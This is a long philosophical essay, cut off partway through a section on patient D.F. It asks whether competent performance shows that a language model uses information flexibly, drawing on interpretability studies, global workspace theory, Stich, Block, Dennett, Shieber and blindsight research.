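# Whether competent behaviour shows that an AI system uses information flexibly

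## What does it mean to use an input for general purposes?

An AI system uses information flexibly when it uses what it extracts from an input for many different purposes, including ones unrelated to the extraction. In special-purpose processing, by contrast, the information serves one kind of task and is unavailable to others. Either can produce competence, meaning reliably correct performance on a kind of task, so a good score alone doesn't show which one produced it. The question of whether a system uses information flexibly comes from philosophy and neuroscience, and researchers now also ask it about large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text.

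Suppose someone gives a language model a few paragraphs of Spanish prose, with no mention of what language it is in. The model continues in fluent Spanish, with the correct genders and verb endings, which suggests that it has recognised the language. A person who recognised the language could also name it, reason from it about where the writer may have grown up, or use it in planning, for instance by passing the text to a colleague who speaks Spanish. Does the fluent continuation show that the model can do these things as well?

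Competent behaviour doesn't show that a system can use an input for general purposes. For example, a crude program could continue a text using a table, built from a large multilingual library, that lists the word that most often follows each pair of words. Given two Spanish words, the program will add a third, because Spanish words mostly follow Spanish words. The result will be in Spanish, though bad Spanish. But nothing in the table represents the language of the passage, and the program can't use the table to answer a question about that language or to find a colleague who knows it.

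Large language models are far less crude than this, and any current one will name the language of a passage when asked. But it may not use the same information to name the language as it uses to continue the passage. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) replaced "Spanish" with "French" at one place inside the model. The model then named French as the language of the passage but still continued it in Spanish.

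### How a transformer turns text into an answer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which work roughly as follows. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers, or vector, called the residual stream. At the start, this vector holds little more than the identity of the token. It then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Layers also copy information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at the last word of a passage can carry facts about the whole passage. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are its prediction of the next token.

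One such run through the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. The program adds that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the paragraph is written.

A model can keep an intermediate result in its residual stream or in the text it writes. Suppose a model is given a passage in Spanish and asked to name, in one word, the capital of the European country where most people speak the language of the passage. If it gets to "Madrid" by steps, an earlier layer has to leave something like "Spanish" in the residual stream for a later layer to use. If the model may write at length, it can first write that the passage is in Spanish, and later forward passes can read that sentence like any other text. This is called chain of thought. So a model might fail to carry information from one step to the next within a single forward pass and still manage the task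 by writing the steps down.

Researchers can read and change the vectors between a model's layers. A representation here is a pattern in these vectors that carries information about something. An intervention is a deliberate change to the model's internal activity, made to see which outputs depend on that activity.

### Five claims about one piece of information

"The model has recognised that the passage is Spanish" can mean at least five things, which run roughly from weak to strong:

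1. The information is decodable: an outside observer can read it from the model's internal activity, whether or not the model uses it.
2. The information is causally used in one task: if someone alters it inside the model, the model's answer in that task changes in the matching way.
3. The information can serve in tasks other than the one that gave rise to it.
4. The model can report the information, that is, state it when asked.
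5. The information sits in a shared form that many processes read.

Decoding information from a model's internal vectors is easy, but it does not show that the model uses the information. For example, an observer can collect vectors from thousands of passages in known languages and train a small classifier on them to tell Spanish from French. The vector at the word *perro* at least identifies the word, which is enough to work out the language, so the classifier may be inferring the language when the model never does. To show causal use, one has to intervene by changing Spanish to French inside the model and checking whether it outputs French.

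In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable for a context if it plays a causal role in the response to that context. Otherwise it is inert for that context, even if an observer can decode it. The same representation can therefore be inert while the model continues the passage and deployable when someone asks for the name of the language.

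The terms also apply to a single representation of a fact, as well as to the fact itself. A model may represent the fact that a passage is Spanish in several places, and finding that one of these representations is inert doesn't show whether the others are. If the model keeps writing in Spanish, it is plainly using some information about the language, wherever that information is stored.

Now suppose the intervention works, and the continuation switches to French. That establishes causal use in one task. It doesn't establish that the same representation has any part in choosing the right colleague or the right capital. The model may succeed at all of these because it works out the language several times over, in separate circuits, each for its own purpose. For the stronger property Lepori and colleagues have the term flexibly deployable: a representation has it if it is deployable for contexts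 distinct from the one that gave rise to it. (In their experiments, models often encoded a structure that the prompt defined and then failed to use it.)

That definition doesn't specify how many other contexts are needed or how distinct they must be. A second Spanish passage is a distinct context, but handling it too would show little flexibility. Flexible use, as defined at the start, requires many quite different purposes. It therefore comes in degrees, and one extra task gives evidence for only a small amount of it.

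For a model, reporting a piece of information is one more task, though it looks like the best evidence of flexible use, probably because people rely on one another's reports. A program that handles a company's mail might send Spanish letters to the Spanish-speaking clerk, open the Spanish spelling dictionary and attach the Spanish version of the terms and conditions, but answer "Portuguese" when someone asks what language a letter is in. That program uses the information for several purposes but can't report it. Another program, trained only on labelled passages, might print "Spanish" with perfect reliability but be unable to do anything further with the result.

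A report states the information, while other answers only depend on it. This distinction can look unclear in a system that only produces text, because "Madrid" and "Spanish" are both text outputs.

### One shared store or many private lines

The claim about a shared form concerns mechanism, and a model could satisfy all the other claims without satisfying this one. Two models might each work out the language of a passage once and then use the result to continue the text, name the language, pick the clerk and find the capital. One model puts the result in a shared location, in a format that any process can read. The other sends it to each of the four processes through a separate connection, each with its own format. In both models the information is decodable, causally used, useful beyond its first task and reportable. Nobody could tell the models apart by their answers on these four tasks.

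An intervention could distinguish the two models. Changing what is on the board would alter all four answers, whereas changing what is on one private line would alter only one. The models would probably also differ on a fifth task that nobody thought of during training, because no private line leads to it. This second difference is the reason to care about the mechanism. If a shared form exists, success on a few tasks is some evidence of how the model will do on tasks no one has tried.

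Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988, proposes that the human mind has something like the common board. In this theory, many specialised processors, for functions such as vision, language and movement, work in parallel and largely in isolation, and a shared workspace of limited capacity connects them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, divide the workspace's operation into uptake, processing and broadcast. In uptake, information from the processors competes for a place in the workspace. In processing, the workspace integrates and manipulates the information that gets in. In broadcast, it sends its contents back out to a wide range of processors. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this with a pairwise architecture, in which processors communicate directly with one another. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel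 Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed a neural version of the theory, in which a network of neurons with long-range fibres amplifies one representation and shares it across the cortex. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, attribute people's ability to put the workspace's contents into words to the broadcast reaching the processors that produce speech.

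A model could have something between private lines and a workspace of this kind. In the same set of commentaries, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long separate three possibilities. A model might only have a set of representations that it can report and reason with, each accessible for its own reasons. Perhaps some are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing. It might have a unified stream, in which shared mechanisms govern what gets in and what effects it has. Or it might have the theory's full workspace, which also connects specialised modules and sends the same information to each. Evidence for a set is not yet evidence for a stream, and the word "workspace" can easily lead readers to assume all of these features.

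### Stich, Evans and Block

Philosophers drew distinctions of this kind long before language models existed. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, distinguished beliefs from subdoxastic states, which help to cause beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. His example from grammar is close to the Spanish passage. Speakers can tell at once whether a new sentence of their language is grammatical, but they can't say how they do it. Stich assumes for the sake of argument that their brains store the rules of the grammar. A speaker whose brain stores a certain rule *r* might come to believe that if *r* holds, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The speaker still wouldn't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, although a linguist who explicitly believes *r* very likely would.

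Stich draws two marks of belief from cases like this. The first is access, meaning that under normal conditions people can report their beliefs and become aware of them. The second is inferential integration. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief, given suitable further beliefs, can serve as a premise for inferring almost any other. Subdoxastic states belong to separate special-purpose subsystems that have few and narrow links to and from the rest of the mind. For example, the visual system registers small differences between the images in the two eyes. That information can lead to beliefs about which things look nearer and to little else, and probably no belief can lead by inference to the state that registers it.

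Whether a system uses an input for general purposes does not depend on how sophisticated the processing is. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had argued that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina, and that the states involved therefore count as beliefs. Stich was largely willing to grant the inference but denied that the states are beliefs, because a state can take part in elaborate inferences within its own subsystem and remain cut off from everything outside. Similarly, the computation that keeps a language model's long Spanish text grammatical may be very intricate, but that does not show whether anything else in the model can use the results.

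Another of Stich's examples bears on how to test for access. In experiments by E. H. Hess, men judged a woman more attractive in a photograph retouched to enlarge her pupils, and most could not point to any difference from the original. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if someone had asked. Stich prefers to say that the question would have led them to form a new belief, whereas a question about your mother's maiden name brings up a belief you already had. The same ambiguity arises when someone asks a model which language a passage is in, because the information may already have been available for general use, or the question may have caused the model to make it available.

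Stich's two marks usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a blog post that shares its title with Stich's paper, describes a hypothetical person who is disposed to judge that a principle of syntax is true, and who believes that if it is true then Chomsky is mistaken, but who is not disposed to combine the two. This person can report the principle but doesn't reuse it, like the program that can only print "Spanish".

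The philosopher Gareth Evans approached generality through the parts that make up thoughts. He first formulated the Generality Constraint in 1982, according to *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011). Roughly, anyone who can think that *a* is F must have the concepts needed to think that *a* is G, for every property G they have a conception of. Philosophers usually add that such a thinker can also think that *b* is F and that *c* is F. So a system that can think that this passage is Spanish should also be able to think that this passage is old, or that the song on the radio is Spanish, provided it has the other concepts. The table of word pairs clearly fails this test. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one.

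Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, borrowed Stich's phrase "inferentially promiscuous" for what has become the standard definition of access. A state is access-conscious if, in virtue of someone's having it, a representation of its content is inferentially promiscuous ("poised for use as a premise in reasoning") and poised for the rational control of action and of speech. Block thinks these three conditions are jointly sufficient but not all necessary. He treats speech as the least important because chimpanzees should be able to qualify, though he grants that it is often the best practical guide.

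In the definition, "poised" makes access a matter of disposition, as Stoljar points out in *In Praise of Poise*, so the information needn't be in use at the moment, but it must be available. Block compares a thought to his car, which is accessible to him now but won't be later when his wife has it. "Rational" excludes cases where information merely pushes behaviour one way or another, such as the correct guesses of brain-damaged patients about things they say they cannot see. Block acknowledges that access "comes in various degrees and kinds" and that he chose the notion his argument needed. The choice matters a good deal for language models, because a fluent continuation is a kind of speech under the control of information about the language. Without the word "rational", even the table of word pairs would meet the condition on speech.

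The three accounts classify cases differently because they concern different things. Evans's constraint concerns the range of thoughts a thinker can have, so a person in dreamless sleep can still satisfy it. That person may not meet Block's requirement, because there may be nothing in their mind that is poised for action. Stich is concerned with the kind of subsystem a state belongs to and the range of inferences that lead into and out of it, and neither of his two marks involves guiding action. His mark of access also depends on what normal adult speakers can report, so it is little help in judging a chimpanzee. Block's conditions on reasoning and action come closest to flexible use as defined here, and report is a useful but fallible sign of such use.

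Block's main purpose was to distinguish access from experience, meaning what it is like to be in a state. Access is a functional notion that depends only on what a representation does in the system around it. Whether either can occur without the other is disputed. Butlin and his co-authors report that Block and others hold that people have experiences they lack access to, while some defenders of global workspace theory hold that access is all there is to consciousness.

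## Why might competent behaviour fail to show flexible use?

Nobody can observe access directly, so people usually infer it from success. Suppose a language model writes a long passage of Spanish in which every adjective agrees in gender with its noun. It is natural to conclude that the model knows the genders of these nouns and can do other things with that knowledge, such as listing the feminine nouns or correcting a student's homework. Written out, the inference goes like this:

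1. The system succeeds at a task that requires certain information about the input.
2. So it represents that information.
3. Information that a system represents for one task is available for others.
4. So the system can use the information generally.

Premise 1 can be false because the system was lucky, which more trials will reveal, or because the task required less than it seemed to. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it ranked "father" above "everybody" and asked what else came to mind about the father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A ranked list of words was enough to keep her conversation going for a while, even though the conversation seemed to require understanding. Testers can guard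 against this by choosing inputs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

The last step follows only if "others" covers a wide range of tasks, in which case there is little left to infer. (Even then, having information available doesn't guarantee success, since a model can't pass a Spanish letter to the right colleague if it doesn't know who speaks Spanish.) The argument therefore depends mostly on premises 2 and 3.

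### Block's table machine

The best-known case against premise 2 is a thought experiment about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, considers the finitely many strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour. A large and clever team keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's replies make sense. The judge then types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine looks for strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on for the rest of the hour.

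This machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed. Yet in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the team did all the thinking beforehand. It also lacks the representations we would expect from premise 2. If the team added Spanish conversations to the list, the machine would answer Spanish with Spanish, but nothing in it would group the Spanish entries together or represent Spanish.

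Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He holds only that at least one kind of processing rules intelligence out, not that an intelligent system must work as people do. If Martians behaved just like us but processed information differently, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He also accepts that we normally judge intelligence by behaviour, but adds that behaviour can mislead. In one of his examples, Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He plays brilliantly without devising any of his moves, because he copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board.

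Block says the table lacks "richness" of information processing. He suggests that this richness may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say much more. *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, a reply whose title reverses that of Block's paper, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it isn't intelligent.

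### What the size objection rules out

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible sequences of only 100 tokens. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, and even at one atom per entry, a table of all 17-token sequences would need about that many. Most 100-token sequences are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, 10^100 sequences would remain.

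Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, estimated how long a machine could converse using a memorised table. Conversation carries about 17 bits of information a second by his estimate, and every further bit doubles the size of the table. A table that filled the universe could cover about 37 seconds of conversation if it stored one bit in every cube with sides of one Planck length (about 10^-35 metres), which Shieber calls a gross overestimate. A universe ten times as wide would add 0.6 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the store reduces the figure to 27 seconds, and a store one mile in radius with a more reasonable density would cover less than six.

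Block anticipated the objection and gave a figure of 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation. His main reply was that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That reply is enough for his argument about meaning, but it gives no reason to doubt a real system, since no real system is a table of this kind. A real system may still have memorised the answers to many common questions, so testers need some inputs that it is unlikely to have processed before.

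The size objection works against the table because a table needs a separate entry for every input. But a few lines of code can add any two numbers, including pairs that no table could list, so a collection of special-purpose procedures grows with the number of tasks, not the number of possible inputs. A thousand procedures containing a million stored numbers each would fit on a phone. Each procedure might work out a noun's gender separately, without sharing the result. Such a system would represent gender a thousand times over, so premise 2 would be true of it and premise 3 false.

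Block suggested a "hybrid machine" with a fairly small set of stored conversations and a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's. It might do as well in the Turing test as most people, who get bored and misread things. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that the term "tricks" is too broad. He estimates that the full table for an hour's conversation would have about 10^17,500 nodes and doubts that any short list of tricks would shrink it much. He thinks anyone who did get the program down to a workable size would have had to solve the hard research problems of AI to do so.

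One of McDermott's examples shows how saving space can lead to sharing. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. The table needs a separate branch for every name he might have given. A programmer can replace all these branches with one by putting the name in a very small shared store that the program reads when it produces later replies.

The number of connections a system would need gives some reason to expect a shared store of information if the system combines information freely, but very little reason if each use draws on one kind at a time. Suppose a system handles 1,000 kinds of information and puts them to 1,000 uses. With a shared store, it needs 2,000 connections, one for each kind and one for each use. With a separate connection from every kind to every use, it needs a million, which is still easily manageable. But if any use might need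 any three kinds at once, and each combination needed its own connection to each use, the total would be about 170 billion.

### Competence without comprehension

Counterexamples to premise 3 are much easier to find, and grammar provides a familiar one. English speakers say "a little old French house" and never "a French old little house". They must be sensitive to what kind of adjective each word is, but few of them can state the rule and, like the speaker in Stich's example, they can't draw conclusions from it. They use the information both to form sentences and to judge other people's, but both uses lie within language. A foreign student who has memorised the rule from a textbook can recite it and use it to mark homework. The student therefore has more access to the information than a native speaker who has never heard of the rule, but may still speak worse English.

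This case assumes that speakers represent the rule, which is open to doubt. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, criticises the idea that people can't use words until they understand what words are and what they mean. He says people gradually learn to use words, later notice that they are using them, and adjust their meanings to match other speakers, mostly without noticing. Someone who takes this view may doubt that ordinary speakers store the rule about adjectives in any form. If they don't, the example counts against premise 2, because speakers are competent without representing the rule. Either way, fluent speech doesn't show that the rule is available for reasoning.

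Psychologists have found that people who see the word "dog" without being aware of it identify "puppy" more easily a few seconds later. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who draw on Bernard Baars's work, no such effect appears with compounds like "potato soup", and Baars's explanation is that only the global workspace can combine the two meanings. If so, the meaning of an unnoticed word can help someone recognise a related word but can't be combined with another meaning.

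Dennett calls the general phenomenon "competence without comprehension". His example in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) is the cuckoo chick, which pushes the host's eggs out of the nest and so gets more of the food. There is a good reason for this behaviour, but the chick doesn't need to know it, and Dennett thinks nothing in the chick represents that reason. He finds the same phenomenon in Alan Turing's discovery that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

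The cuckoo counts more against premise 2 than against premise 3, because the chick never had the information that explains its success. Another of Dennett's examples is better evidence against premise 3. A rat that falls ill after eating can learn from that one experience to avoid the food, which psychologists call the Garcia effect. The rat has learned something about the food, but the learning depends so heavily on smell that the rat is easy to trick. Dennett calls this kind of learning "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model".

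Dennett concludes from such cases that we shouldn't credit an animal with comprehension when competence without comprehension is enough to explain what it does. In *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, Clatterbuck (2018) quotes this rule from Dennett's 2017 book. The reason for it, according to Clatterbuck, is that few individual behaviours, if any, could only have come from a sophisticated process.

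Dennett thinks comprehension comes in degrees, in machines as well as in people, so he isn't a general sceptic about machines. As a system's competence grows, he argues, the claim that it comprehends nothing "sounds less and less persuasive". Living cells are made of parts that understand nothing, and he sees no reason why comprehension should be the one capacity of living things that can't be built from such parts. He also defended the Turing test as strong enough to show thinking, which is consistent with his rule because an hour of open conversation covers far more than one kind of behaviour. But *How humans became intelligent*, The Economist's review of the same book, describes him as doubting that computers would soon comprehend anything, because they lacked autonomy and the social practices that produced comprehension in people.

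Comprehension in Dennett's sense also requires more than access. It includes some grasp of the reasons for what one does, and a system could use a piece of information for many purposes without that grasp. Still, his examples show that animals and people get a lot done without comprehension, so a single success reveals little.

Premise 3 is the weakest part of the argument because more evidence of the same kind doesn't support it. A tester who doubts that the model represents gender can try stranger nouns and longer sentences, and each success makes luck and memorisation less likely. But even a million correctly matched adjectives wouldn't show whether information about gender reaches all of the model's processes or only one, because we would expect the same results in either case.

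### The case for trusting varied behaviour

The best reply is to give up premise 3 altogether. There is no need to infer the other uses of a piece of information from one use if those uses can be tested directly. On Block's definition, access is a disposition. If a model lists the feminine nouns, corrects the homework, explains the joke that depends on a noun's gender and writes a poem without any masculine nouns, it has the disposition, at least to a considerable degree, and there seems to be nothing more to find out.

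*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) illustrates this view by comparing a cold with fluency in Italian. A boy can fake a cold by coughing and staying in bed, because having a cold takes a germ as well as symptoms. But if a man spoke perfect Italian with you for an hour, it would be silly to say he was only faking fluency, because being fluent just is being able to speak like that. Shieber thinks that people who accept the Turing test see intelligence as something like fluency, while those who reject it see it as something like a cold. If access is defined as a disposition, it is like fluency.

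A tester can try only a finite number of tasks, so they have to judge a system's general capacity from a sample. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red region. If 75 of 100 darts land in the red, the region almost certainly covers more than half of the board. He counts a system as having a general capacity if it succeeds on more than half of all possible inputs. The tester draws *k* of these inputs at random. If the system lacks the capacity, the probability that it gets more than three quarters of the sample right is less than e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. No sample can logically prove that the system has the capacity, but the remaining doubt quickly becomes negligible as the sample grows.

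Shieber then adds the limit on storage. A machine that passes a long enough test can't be using Block's table, because the table wouldn't fit in the universe. Behaviour and some very modest physics can thus establish a fact about the machine's insides, that it hasn't memorised all its answers. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument against the Turing test, and leaves open whether some other argument against it succeeds.

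A mathematical result about agents points in the same direction. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a theorem about agents that pursue goals in an environment they can fully observe. If an agent comes within a set margin of the best possible performance on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals, such as steering the environment into a chosen state, it must have learned an accurate predictive model of that environment. The proof shows how an observer can estimate the way the environment works from the actions the agent chooses for different goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this to less general agents. It also restates the original bound, in which the error of the estimate falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* measures how much planning the goals demand. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore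 requires goals that demand a hundred times as much planning.

These results give premise 2 much better support than success on one task could. Applying Shieber's statistics to flexible use takes more care, because his figures hold only for the collection the tester draws from. A test with a thousand Spanish passages to continue varies the input but not the purpose, so success shows only a general capacity to continue Spanish passages. To measure flexible use, a tester would have to draw purposes at random, and nobody has a list of all the purposes a piece of information could serve. Choosing tasks is therefore hard in practice, but on the dispositional view, varied behaviour can still in principle establish access to any degree of confidence short of certainty.

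### One disposition, many mechanisms

Even a perfect sample of behaviour wouldn't show whether a model relies on one shared internal representation, because a model with a separate pathway for each task could pass the same tests. Both kinds of model would have access as a disposition, but through different mechanisms. The theorem about world models doesn't distinguish them either, because it treats the agent as a policy, a rule that assigns actions to situations and goals. A thousand special-purpose procedures that together met the theorem's conditions would also count as containing a world model.

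McDermott's main argument provides an extreme case. Suppose researchers had a program that modelled a human mind. Another program could, in principle, mechanically convert it into a table of all its possible replies for the next hour. The original might keep everything it knows in one shared store, which the table would lack, yet nobody could tell the two apart by talking to them within that hour. McDermott argues, against Block, that if the original had mental states, we should attribute them to the table as well, since the table is only an optimised version of the program. Whether or not he is right about mental states, the program and the table produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

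Dennett and Block came close to this point in 1978, when Dennett commented on an early version of Block's paper. Dennett proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without the required resources growing exponentially, which excludes the lookup table. Block replied that this concedes psychologism, because the definition includes a condition on internal processing. He is right, but the concession is small, and Shieber's argument suggests that behaviour can show whether a system meets the condition.

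Dennett's condition is too weak to show whether the mechanism behind competent behaviour uses information flexibly, because a thousand separate procedures can avoid combinatorial explosion as well as a shared store of information can. Success on a task for which the system has no dedicated procedure would be some evidence of a shared store. This evidence is hard to get for a language model, because its training text is so large and varied that few tasks are certain to be new to it.

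## What do patients who act on things they deny seeing show?

A native speaker's feel for the order of adjectives is weak evidence against premise 3, because the speaker may not represent the rule at all. Some people with brain damage provide a better test, because they respond correctly to objects they say they can't see or can't describe. Experimenters can then check whether the information a patient uses for one task is available for another.

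### Blindsight

Most of the visual information that leaves the eyes goes to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain. Each side of this area deals with the opposite half of the visual field, so a person who loses the left side seems unable to see things to the right. G.Y., the patient researchers have studied most, lost the left side in a traffic accident when he was eight. Phillips reports in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that G.Y. says he has lost all the vision to his right, and that as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. An earlier patient, D.B., had damage on the right side and said he saw nothing to his left.

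Animals can't say what they see, so researchers test their vision by making them choose. In the 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and others tried the same method on patients. In a forced-choice test, the experimenter shows something in the blind area and the patient has to pick one of a few answers, guessing if necessary. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, D.B. could tell X's from O's and horizontal lines from vertical ones well above chance, and did better with larger figures. When he had to guess where a light had flashed, his eye movements matched its position only weakly, but he pointed close to the right place.

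G.Y. did even better in an experiment where a black circle flashed during one of two short intervals and he had to say which. At two positions where he knew to expect the circle, he was right 98% and 97% of the time, yet he reported no awareness of it on more than a third of those trials. Weiskrantz, who called the phenomenon blindsight, notes in *Blindsight revisited* (1996) that patients typically say they are "just guessing".

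Weiskrantz also describes an experiment in which G.Y. used two keys to indicate the direction a spot had moved and two to report whether he had any experience of it, however slight. As the contrast between the spot and the background fell, he reported an experience on far fewer trials, but his judgements of direction stayed accurate. When the spot moved slowly, he reported no experience at all and still judged its direction well.

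Some of these abilities are less impressive than they look. G.Y. could identify a patch as red or green almost perfectly, but Phillips describes experiments in which he lost this ability when the patch came into view slowly. When telling red from blue, G.Y. scored 92%, but this fell to 48%, about chance, when he opened his eyes only after the patch had appeared. He may have had information only about how strongly a sudden change stood out, and not about colour. If so, the error is in premise 1, because the task required less than it seemed to.

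### What the prompt supplies

Many researchers hold that people with blindsight never act on information from their blind area unless someone asks them to. The psychologist Anthony Marcel made the much-repeated remark that a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water there. Phillips calls the example fanciful, since these patients could hardly recognise a glass. One patient, D.B., couldn't tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, or say whether two figures in his blind area were the same.

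Prompting still matters because the prompt supplies much of the information G.Y. needs to answer. When an experimenter asks him whether the spot went up or down, he learns that there was a spot, that it moved, and that he should choose between two answers. The visual signal only has to make him more likely to choose the right one. To use the signal unprompted, he would have to think that something is moving upwards over there without being told that anything was there. A correct forced choice is therefore much weaker evidence of access than an unprompted remark would be.

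In his 1995 paper on access, Block imagined a "superblindsight" patient who has learned to prompt himself instead of relying on the experimenter. He just knows that there is an X in his blind area, much as some people just know what time it is, although he has no visual experience of the X. He can mention it, draw conclusions from it and decide to walk towards it. Block used him as an example of access without experience, and thought that no real patient was like this.

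The superblindsight patient could get the same score on a forced-choice test as an ordinary blindsight patient. A tester can't tell from the score which of them has access, and so has to find out what each does when nobody asks. A real patient who learned to ask himself "X or O?" every few seconds would fall between the two, because he would have gained something but would still depend on having thought of the right question.

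Phillips objects to drawing conclusions from the lack of unprompted action for several reasons. People ignore many things they are aware of, such as the hum of a computer fan. Most patients can also rely on the intact half of their visual field. T.N., a patient with damage on both sides of the brain, walked unaided down a corridor and avoided the obstacles in it, which looks spontaneous, though the case is controversial. And a patient who doubts that anything is there has no reason to reach for it, even if he has some information about it.

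### Cautious reporting

That last objection is part of a larger argument by Phillips, who thinks that people with blindsight have conscious vision in the affected area, but that it is so poor and unlike ordinary vision that they are reluctant to report it. His thesis is about experience, but it also matters for access. If a patient has the information and is merely cautious about reporting it, the patient's denial doesn't show that the information was unavailable for report.

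The argument relies on signal detection theory, which treats a judgement as a decision based on noisy evidence. On each trial the patient has some internal evidence that a stimulus is present. This evidence is stronger on average when there is a stimulus, but it varies, so some trials without a stimulus produce more evidence than some trials with one. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The patient says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold called the response criterion. In a published debate, Phillips and Block discuss the "problem of the criterion" this creates, which is that a person may say no either because he lacks the information or because he has set the criterion high.

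Suppose that *d′* is 1 and that the criterion lies 1.87 standard deviations above the midpoint between the two averages, about where Phillips says it lay for G.Y. in one experiment. Such a patient will say yes on only about 9% of the trials with a stimulus and 1% of those without, so he will seem almost completely blind. But if he has to say which of two intervals contained the stimulus, he can use the same evidence without a criterion, by picking the interval with more of it, and he will be right about 76% of the time.

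Caution seems to play a part in these denials. G.Y. hardly ever pressed a key for lights in his blind area when told to press it if he saw something, but he pressed it for lights across large parts of that area when told to press it if he was aware of something. In *Seeing without Seeing?* (2008), Overgaard and colleagues had a patient known as GR rate her experience on a four-point scale that included "weak glimpse", instead of answering yes or no. Phillips reports that her accuracy then seemed to be above chance only when she had at least a vague experience.

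He draws a similar conclusion from another patient, SL, but her results don't support it well. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (2016), she judged whether easily distinguishable stimuli were vertical or horizontal. She was right 55% of the time when she reported no experience and 53% when she reported a brief glimpse. Neither figure was reliably above chance, so the glimpses didn't help her judge the orientation.

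Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply to Phillips with an experiment that made G.Y. equally accurate on both sides by showing him weaker stimuli on his good side. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% in the blind area. General caution or boredom can't easily explain the difference, because both figures come from the same man in the same session. He also bet on his answers equally often on both sides, but in the blind area his bets were a poorer guide to which answers were right, so he seems to have known that he was doing well there without knowing on which trials.

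Phillips replies that equal scores can come from different information. A colour-blind person can tell that a traffic light means stop from its position, while someone who can't see shapes can tell from its colour. If what G.Y. has in the blind area is very unlike ordinary sight, he may reasonably set a higher criterion for it.

A better test measures sensitivity separately from the criterion. Using such a test, Azzopardi and Cowey (1997) found in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?* that G.Y., unlike people with normal sight, was more sensitive in forced choice than when answering yes or no. Caution alone can't easily explain this, since it should leave sensitivity unchanged. But their later paper, *Blindsight and visual awareness*, found the difference only for static targets. For moving targets, a shift in G.Y.'s criterion was enough to explain the results.

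Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that G.Y.'s criterion for static targets might be unstable. If a criterion varies from trial to trial as much as the evidence does, measured sensitivity in a yes-or-no task falls by about 30%, while sensitivity in a forced-choice task doesn't change. Phillips adopts this explanation and suggests that G.Y. can't keep his criterion stable because he uses the affected side of his vision so little in daily life. Michel and Lau ask why his criterion would then be unstable for static targets but not for moving ones. They think the instability may itself result from a lack of awareness, which would leave the patient with nothing to base a stable criterion on. They also argue that perception may have its own criterion. Activity below it would produce no experience of the stimulus, wherever the person sets the criterion for answering.

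The dispute is unresolved, and blindsight is a less certain counterexample to premise 3 than its fame suggests. The results with static targets are the best evidence that some information guides forced choices but is missing from what patients report. G.Y. also did badly when he had to name the place where a target had not appeared, though Phillips thinks caution can explain this too.

### The woman who could post a card

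Caution is a less plausible explanation in the case of D.F. In 1988, when she was 34, she nearly died of carbon monoxide poisoning. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, report that afterwards she could still see colours and textures fairly well but could no longer recognise even simple shapes, or tell a square block from a rectangular one.

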